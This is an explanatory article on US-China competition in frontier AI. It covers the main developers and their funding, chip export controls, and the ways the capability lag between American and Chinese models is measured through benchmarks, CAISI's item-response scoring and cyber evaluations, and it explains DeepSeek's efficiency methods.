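# The United States, China and frontier AI: DeepSeek, Ernie and the competition over models and computing power

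## The two countries, their developers and what they compete over

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence models, and each government treats the other's progress as a strategic concern. American companies lead, and their lead is usually expressed as a capability lag, meaning how many months earlier American models reached the level of China's best current model. By July 2026 the lag had shrunk from as much as five years to a few months, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers and charge for access, while many leading Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. The US government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have had to work with less computing power.

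### How developers build and run a model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a frontier model of 2024 is ordinary now.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and other data, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. The Chinese search company Baidu released one such pretrained model, Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, on 6 November 2026. It has 280 billion parameters and learned from 33.5 trillion tokens, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI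 Model* (2026).

However, the model uses only 14 billion of those parameters for any single token. This design is called mixture of experts. The network contains many blocks, the "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them to process each token.

The design reduces compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per training token. For Ernie 5.5 Flash Base that gives 6 × 14 billion × 33.5 trillion, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations per second would finish training in about 81 days. If every token passed through all 280 billion parameters, the same chips would need almost four and a half years. These figures are rough because the rule leaves out some operations,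 such as those that relate distant parts of a long text to each other. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the router may select any expert and all 280 billion parameters must therefore be loaded. At one byte each, they fill 280 gigabytes.

After pretraining, a model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is the later training that makes it a useful product. Developers usually show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. Much of the compute at this stage goes into generating the attempts. Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, the first post-trained version of Ernie 5.5, five days after the base model, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API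 access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026).

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. By a similar rule of thumb, each token takes two operations per active parameter, or 28 billion for the Ernie model, which is tiny compared with training. But a popular service produces tokens for millions of people, and models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer need many more tokens per request. A company can therefore train a model and still lack the chips to serve it. Demand for Kimi K3 strained the computing capacity of its developer, the Beijing start-up Moonshot, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

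An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, or weights, are public. Journalists often call such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most releases leave out the training data. Baidu first offered the post-trained Ernie model only through its cloud platform, where customers sent requests to Baidu's machines. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Baidu published the weights on 24 November. The difference matters for governance because a company can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model when it runs on the company's own servers, but not when a copy runs on somebody else's computer.

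Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the other model many questions and uses the answers as training examples. Laboratories commonly do this with their own systems to turn a large model into a small, cheap one. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of doing it with American models on a large scale, and Beijing calls the accusations baseless. If the accusations are true, some of what American companies spend on training also improves their competitors' models.

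### The American developers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. It makes the Claude models, and Amazon and Google are among its large investors. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, DW compared it with Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI, also in San Francisco, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and brought language models to the general public with the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft is a major shareholder. Google develops its Gemini models through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Unlike the other two, Google has a very profitable advertising business to pay for the work. It also designs its own AI chips.

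American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars advancing AI, DW reported, and by July 2026 investors valued some of them at nearly a trillion dollars each.

### The Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, according to Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026). The Hangzhou-based company took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan (US$59.2 billion), as reported in Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own, although earlier speculation was that a state semiconductor fund would lead the round. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top outside backers, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus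 round with an unusual structure* (2026).

A second, larger round followed in November. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount, but press reports put it at up to 105.5 billion yuan, and the valuation rose to about 615.5 billion yuan (US$91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, appear in the registration records.

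Liang kept control of DeepSeek after the new investment. The new investors put their capital into a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, and a company 99% owned by Liang manages the partnership. The investors share in any profit, but Liang decides how the partnership acts. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), put Liang's combined direct and indirect stake at about 67.42%. Tencent and CATL, the largest contributors, each supplied just under a tenth of the partnership's capital. Each therefore has an interest of less than 2% in DeepSeek through the partnership, and China Mobile's is smaller. Shareholding is only one of the ways the Chinese state can influence a company.

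Baidu is an older and more conventional business. It started in 2000, runs China's best-known search engine, and is listed on Nasdaq in New York and in Hong Kong. Its co-founder and chief executive, Robin Li, had 18.6% of the shares but 59.9% of the votes in January 2026, according to Baidu's *Form 20-F*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. His share of the votes is larger because most of his shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. Li's wife, Melissa Ma, had another 11.4% of the votes.

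Baidu pays for AI from its existing cash, loans and the income from its other businesses. Its capital spending, mostly on servers and other computing equipment, was 12.1 billion yuan (US$1.7 billion) in 2025, and its research and development spending fell to 20.4 billion yuan from 24.2 billion two years earlier. DeepSeek's November round alone was worth more than eight times Baidu's 2025 capital spending. But Baidu is not short of money. It held 239.4 billion yuan in cash, deposits and similar investments at the end of 2025. It also reported 40.0 billion yuan of revenue from its AI businesses that year, up 48%, with about half coming from renting out AI computing infrastructure. Its standing as a model developer is weaker. In August 2026, according to TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026), its managers promised that Ernie would return to the industry's top tier,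 which amounted to admitting that it had dropped out.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models. It has released many of them with open weights and kept some of the largest to itself. Alibaba also invests in Moonshot, whose other backers include Tencent and China Mobile, according to China Money Network. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 after doing AI research at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the Ernie model described above. Moonshot had to unwind an overseas holding company to satisfy Chinese regulators before it applied confidentially to sell shares in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

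Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and their price has swung widely. Jiang put its market value at US$95 billion in mid-June 2026, and China Money Network put it at US$66 billion in early September.

### What the two countries compete over

The United States and China compete over at least five things in AI, and a lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. Politicians and journalists in both countries speak of an AI race, which suggests a single finish line. The Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, with the researchers Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, discusses how the two countries' AI strategies differ.

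The contest to build the most capable model attracts the most attention. Washington regards a lead as critical because, according to DW, whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily, economically and technologically for years. Companies need chips to gain that lead because computing power limits how large a model they can train, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls, which require a licence to send certain chips, tools or services to certain countries or companies.

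The two countries also compete over how widely AI is used across the economy. Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices already rely widely on domestic models, many of them cheaper and somewhat less capable than the American ones. Alvin W. Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98% of customers a difference of one or two per cent is not worth paying ten to twenty times more. If Graylin is right, a country can get most of the economic benefit of AI without the best model. His argument is weaker where a small advantage decides the outcome, such as in finding a software flaw before an attacker does.

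The same difference in price helps Chinese developers win customers abroad, including in the United States. In September 2026, Moonshot was negotiating revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google under which they would host Kimi on their cloud services, according to China Money Network. Two months earlier, President Donald Trump had threatened to block American access to Chinese models.

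Military advantage is the hardest of the five to judge from outside. Armed forces can use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations, attack computer networks and guide weapons, but they seldom publish how well their systems work. Researchers can test a commercial model or estimate a chip factory's output, but they have no comparable way to rank two armies' use of AI.

The sections below focus on models and chips, and on three questions that competition over them raises for governance: which controls work, whether rivalry makes developers less careful, and what the two governments can agree on. They cover economic use, customers abroad and military advantage where relevant to those questions.

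### Timeline

- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes a national AI plan, with the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **October 2022:** BIS imposes broad export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** Baidu introduces its chatbot, Ernie Bot.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and American technology shares fall.
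- **May 2026:** Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, meet in Beijing, the first of three meetings by late November that Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot unveils Kimi K3.
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
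- **6 November 2026:** Baidu publishes the weights of Ernie 5.5 Flash Base.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

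## How the gap between American and Chinese models is measured

Researchers test AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To estimate a lag in capability from the scores, they put American and Chinese models on one scale and compare release dates. The estimate depends heavily on the tasks. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, estimates of the lag behind the American frontier range from about two months to about eight.

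The eight-month estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department re-established it under its new name in June 2025, according to NIST.

### CAISI's scoring method

CAISI uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing. A student's percentage mark depends partly on how hard the exam was, so marks from different exams are hard to compare. Item response theory addresses this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

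Each model has a single ability, θ, and each task has a single difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. If its ability is 2 units higher, it succeeds about 88% of the time, and if it is 2 units lower, about 12%. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI (2026) chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

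A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as they have enough tests in common to link their results. CAISI could therefore place 35 models on one scale using 16 benchmarks, even though some were too easy for recent models and others too hard for older ones.

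The tests vary greatly in size: SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model must fix real faults in published software, has 489 problems in CAISI's version, while one of the mathematics tests has 30. If every task counted equally, the large tests would dominate the result. CAISI instead gives equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. These weights are a judgement about what matters. Someone who cared mainly about office work or writing would choose other domains and might get a different lag.

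Another weakness of published benchmarks is that their questions and answers may end up in the training data, because developers train their models on much of the internet. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. CAISI included two tests with tasks that are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built itself, the model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. The other test is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning problems from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means that a few outside organisations may have seen the tasks.

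The last step converts the difference in ability into a lag in months. CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits one straight line to the American frontier models and another to the Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) counts a model as frontier if its ability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country, and starts the lines with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model with support for reasoning. For each new Chinese model, CAISI also finds the American model with the most similar ability and compares their release dates. This simpler method responds at once when one country's models suddenly improve, but it relies on only two models. The fitted lines respond more slowly because they assume steady progress.

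### The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips in April 2026, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and published the results on 1 May. The table compares V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (not public) | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
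| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall rating | All five | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

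In mathematics, V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 and slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. It was far behind both on the two tests that are not fully public and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking challenges. CAISI ran only some of those challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the rest of the score with the statistical model. Overall, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the trend lines also showed a lag of about eight months.

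The overall rating is the ability θ on a more familiar scale, like the Elo ratings of chess players. According to CAISI, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, or 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5. So if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, those of GPT-5.5 are 12.5 to 1, and GPT-5.5 solves the task about 93% of the time. (CAISI's July report gives the scale as a factor of 10 for every 400 points. That makes the ratio about 14, and the probability is still 93%.)

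The same difference in rating matters most on hard tasks. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, the statistical model predicts that GPT-5.5 solves it about 60% of the time. If V4 Pro already solves it 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 can improve on that by less than three percentage points. Their similar scores in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that the two are equally capable in the subject. The tests are contests for secondary school students, and frontier models now solve almost all the problems. On the 30-question OTIS-AIME test, the difference between 97% and 100% is one question. Research mathematics might separate the two models much more clearly.

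A single rating also hides differences between kinds of task. V4 Pro is slightly better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and 16 percentage points worse on PortBench, but the one-parameter model uses a single ability to explain both results. The eight-month gap is therefore an average across skills in which V4 Pro was nearly level and others in which it was well behind.

The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by months, much more than statistical error does. If GPT-5 had about the same rating as V4 Pro, American models gained some 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points amounts to about two weeks.

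### Disputes over CAISI's result

DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. Its published benchmark scores were even more favourable, and CAISI noted that they put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older. Developers choose which results to publish, so a flattering selection is to be expected, but CAISI's selection is also open to objections.

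Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks in PortBench or check how CAISI scored them, although CAISI has promised a detailed description. CAISI also belongs to the same department as BIS, which enforces the export controls on China. A long lag suits officials who want to show that the controls work and that American models are worth buying, but officials who want tighter controls can make more use of a short lag.

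CAISI's main reply is that it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance. This rules out dropping a test because V4 Pro did well on it, but the set could still have favoured American models from the start. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, to show that it was running the model correctly. That is good evidence for tests in which a model only answers a question. It is weaker evidence for PortBench and the hacking challenges, in which the model works through many steps with software tools and its score depends on the tools and on how much text it may produce. CAISI gave all models the same tools and comparable limits, but a developer could argue that its model does better with tools built for it. CAISI says that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' for reasons of this kind.

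Independent evidence supports the view that public tests understate the lag. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. This split closely resembles the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI. Leaked answers may explain it, but private tests are also often newer and demand different skills, so a model could do worse on them even if no developer had trained on a public test.

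Critics can also question CAISI's cost comparison. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model with a rating of 749. V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This shows that an American company could sell similar ability at a similar price, but a customer who now pays for a leading American model might save much more by switching to V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which performed about as well on the institute's short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4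 Pro $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices.

### Why other estimates are shorter

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, over a period of several years.

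The two Epoch AI figures cover different groups of models as well as different periods. A comparison of open and closed models is usually a proxy for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. But the proxy leaves out closed models from Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and in earlier years the leading open-weight models included Llama, from the American company Meta.

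Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models to help customers choose between them, publishes an Intelligence Index. As of October 2026, the index combines ten tests, including Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* converts index scores into a lag in months by finding the first closed model with the same score as each open one. V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, with the same score as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind.

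CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 and found its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, a model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI is unlikely to have handicapped the Chinese model in this assessment, since it ran the mathematics tests with Z.ai's own prompt, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

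| Measure | Lag of V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking only | no figure | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated attack on a network | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, converted in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |

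The estimated lag in the first row shrank by two months between April and June, but some of that improvement may come from changes CAISI made to its tests. The 15 benchmarks used for the GLM-5.2 estimate no longer include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and they add a new hacking test.

The two British measures show that the length of a task affects the gap. UK AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. Its simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Both Chinese models were further behind on the simulated attack. UK AISI considers that result weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. PortBench also requires sustained work, so difficulty with long tasks may explain V4 Pro's low score there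 as much as leaked answers on other benchmarks do.

Analysts disagree even about the size of past gaps. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Converting the Artificial Analysis index into months puts the widest gap, 9.8 months, just one month earlier, with DeepSeek V3. A benchmark that distinguishes well between one year's models is often too hard or too easy for another year's. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* addresses this by dividing the history into eras and judging each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered then.

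### Ratings from user votes

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. That figure comes from user votes, so it cannot be compared with a lag of several months.

On the voting website, Arena, a visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor chooses the better answer, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. From a large number of votes, a statistical model estimates a rating R for each AI model so that the probability of model A beating model B is

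P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is the same curve that CAISI uses, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes. A 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model odds of 10 to 1.

Suppose the leading American model has a rating of 1,500 and the leading Chinese model 1,460. The formula predicts that the American model wins about 56% of the votes. The ratings differ by 2.7%, but that percentage has no meaning because the ratings have no natural zero. If the website added 1,000 points to every rating, the predictions would stay the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

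Even the 56% can conceal a large difference in ability, because most people ask for things that both models do well. If votes split evenly on the nine requests in ten that are easy, and the stronger model wins 90% of votes on the tenth, it wins 54% of all votes, a lead of about 28 points. With only the hard requests, its lead would be about 380 points. Voters also have trouble judging answers to hard requests. Few can check a long proof or a large piece of software before they vote, so a confident, well-written wrong answer may win.

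Votes measure how satisfied people are with a model in everyday use, which is what matters for Graylin's argument about price. They are a poor guide to which country's models can find a dangerous software flaw or do a week of research.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The downward trend is informative, but the size of such a gap depends on how difficult the tests are. In CAISI's results, for example, V4 Pro scored 3% lower than GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and 44% lower on PortBench.

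### Estimates from July to December 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes tested it together within a week. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and does not estimate an overall lag. In one test, ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and must build the most powerful attack it can. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The top American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

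Kimi K3 came closer to the leading American models in the 32-step simulated attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The simulated network has no defenders and contains a deliberate way in, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

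Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Based on their own tests, they compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic had announced that model about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Epoch AI measured a longer lag. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two estimates may differ partly because models that can all build an attack can still succeed at different rates.

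Chinese models came closest to the American frontier with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Its predecessor scored 44, according to Schock (2026) in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 all scored 53. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier.

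The near tie lasted only a few weeks. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, so scores from different months are not always comparable.

For that reason Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, used a different Artificial Analysis scale in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he counted how many days before the weights' release a public closed model had first reached the same score. On this measure the leading Chinese models have been catching up. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

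On 3 December, however, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Its score of 337 had not changed, and neither had the date on which Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. The extra 29 days are the time since Moonshot published the weights. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly, so it is at its lowest on release day. It also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and measured to the first day of access, the lag was 52 days.

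Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on 3 December with 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. An American business that wants to run a model on its own machines can get one from China that is about three months more advanced on this scale.

The most recent figure for the gap between the public frontier and the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months. This does not show that the gap has narrowed from the eight months CAISI measured, because V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's tests and about two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index at the same time. Kimi K3.1 Pro might also look weaker on private tests and long tasks.

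### Models that developers have not released

These estimates mostly date American progress by when models were released to the public. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers test a finished model for weeks or months and often use it themselves before they release it, and some models never reach the public in their strongest form.

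Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. CAISI was able to test it for the GLM-5.2 report, and it scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Measuring the American frontier only by products on general sale would have left out the strongest of these models.

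Whether to count an unreleased model depends on the purpose of the comparison. A business choosing a supplier can ignore it, because the business cannot buy it. But it matters to a government worried about cyberattacks and to anyone who wants to know how soon AI will speed up AI research, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to help develop its next one.

Chinese developers also delay releasing their models, so the true lag is the measured lag plus the American delay minus the Chinese delay. If American companies waited five months on average and Chinese companies one, a measured lag of three months would mean a true lag of seven. Outsiders don't know either delay precisely.

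## How DeepSeek came close to the frontier

DeepSeek came within months of the American frontier mainly by using each chip more efficiently. Its technical reports give the size of each model and explain the methods, so outsiders can check much of the arithmetic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about their leading models.

### The models from V3 to V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. It had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia had designed the H800 for China after the export controls of October 2022. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100, the leading chip of the time, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

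R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made it by giving V3 further training in reasoning, so the two models are the same size. V3.2, from December 2025, also kept V3's size but handled long texts more efficiently. To introduce that change, DeepSeek trained the model on about 946 billion more tokens, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an unsigned technical explainer.

For V4, DeepSeek pretrained two models from scratch and released previews of both on 24 April 2026. V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3, because each layer has 384 experts instead of 256 and each expert is 50% larger. V4.1 Flash, the smallest model in a redesigned family, came out on 10 September 2026 and also interprets images. The sizes in the table come from the V3 report and its successors, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

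| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Pretraining tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | as V3 | as V3 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | V3's plus later additions | somewhat more than V3 |
| V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
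| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last column multiplies active parameters by tokens by six, the rule of thumb from the first section, and covers pretraining only. The figure for V4.1 Flash assumes every training token uses all 16 billion parameters, and excludes the model's additional 196 billion parameters in lookup tables.

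DeepSeek had not released V4.1 Pro by 23 November 2026. The latest entry on its list of releases was an update to V4.1 Flash on 17 October.

### Keeping the experts busy

Most of V3's saving in compute comes from its mixture-of-experts design. For each token, V3 selects 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so it does about one-eighteenth of the computation it would need if it used all 671 billion parameters.

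The design can fail if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, which then become a bottleneck while the others learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse because it conflicts with the goal of predicting text.

V3 relies mainly on a different correction. The router gives expert i a score sᵢ for the current token, and a separate number bᵢ records whether that expert has been overloaded. The router then chooses the eight experts with the highest values of

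sᵢ + bᵢ

After each training step, the algorithm lowers bᵢ slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. This changes which experts receive tokens, but the original scores sᵢ alone determine how much each chosen expert contributes to the result.

The experts are spread over many chips, so tokens have to travel between them. In V3's training, this traffic would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips calculated on one batch of data while they sent another, and it limited each token to experts on at most four machines. The H800's slow connections made this engineering more valuable to DeepSeek than to a company with H100s.

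### Shrinking the attention memory

A model refers back to earlier text through attention. For every earlier token, it has calculated a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is now, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. It stores both in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with the text and takes up the chip's fast memory, which limits how many customers one chip can serve.

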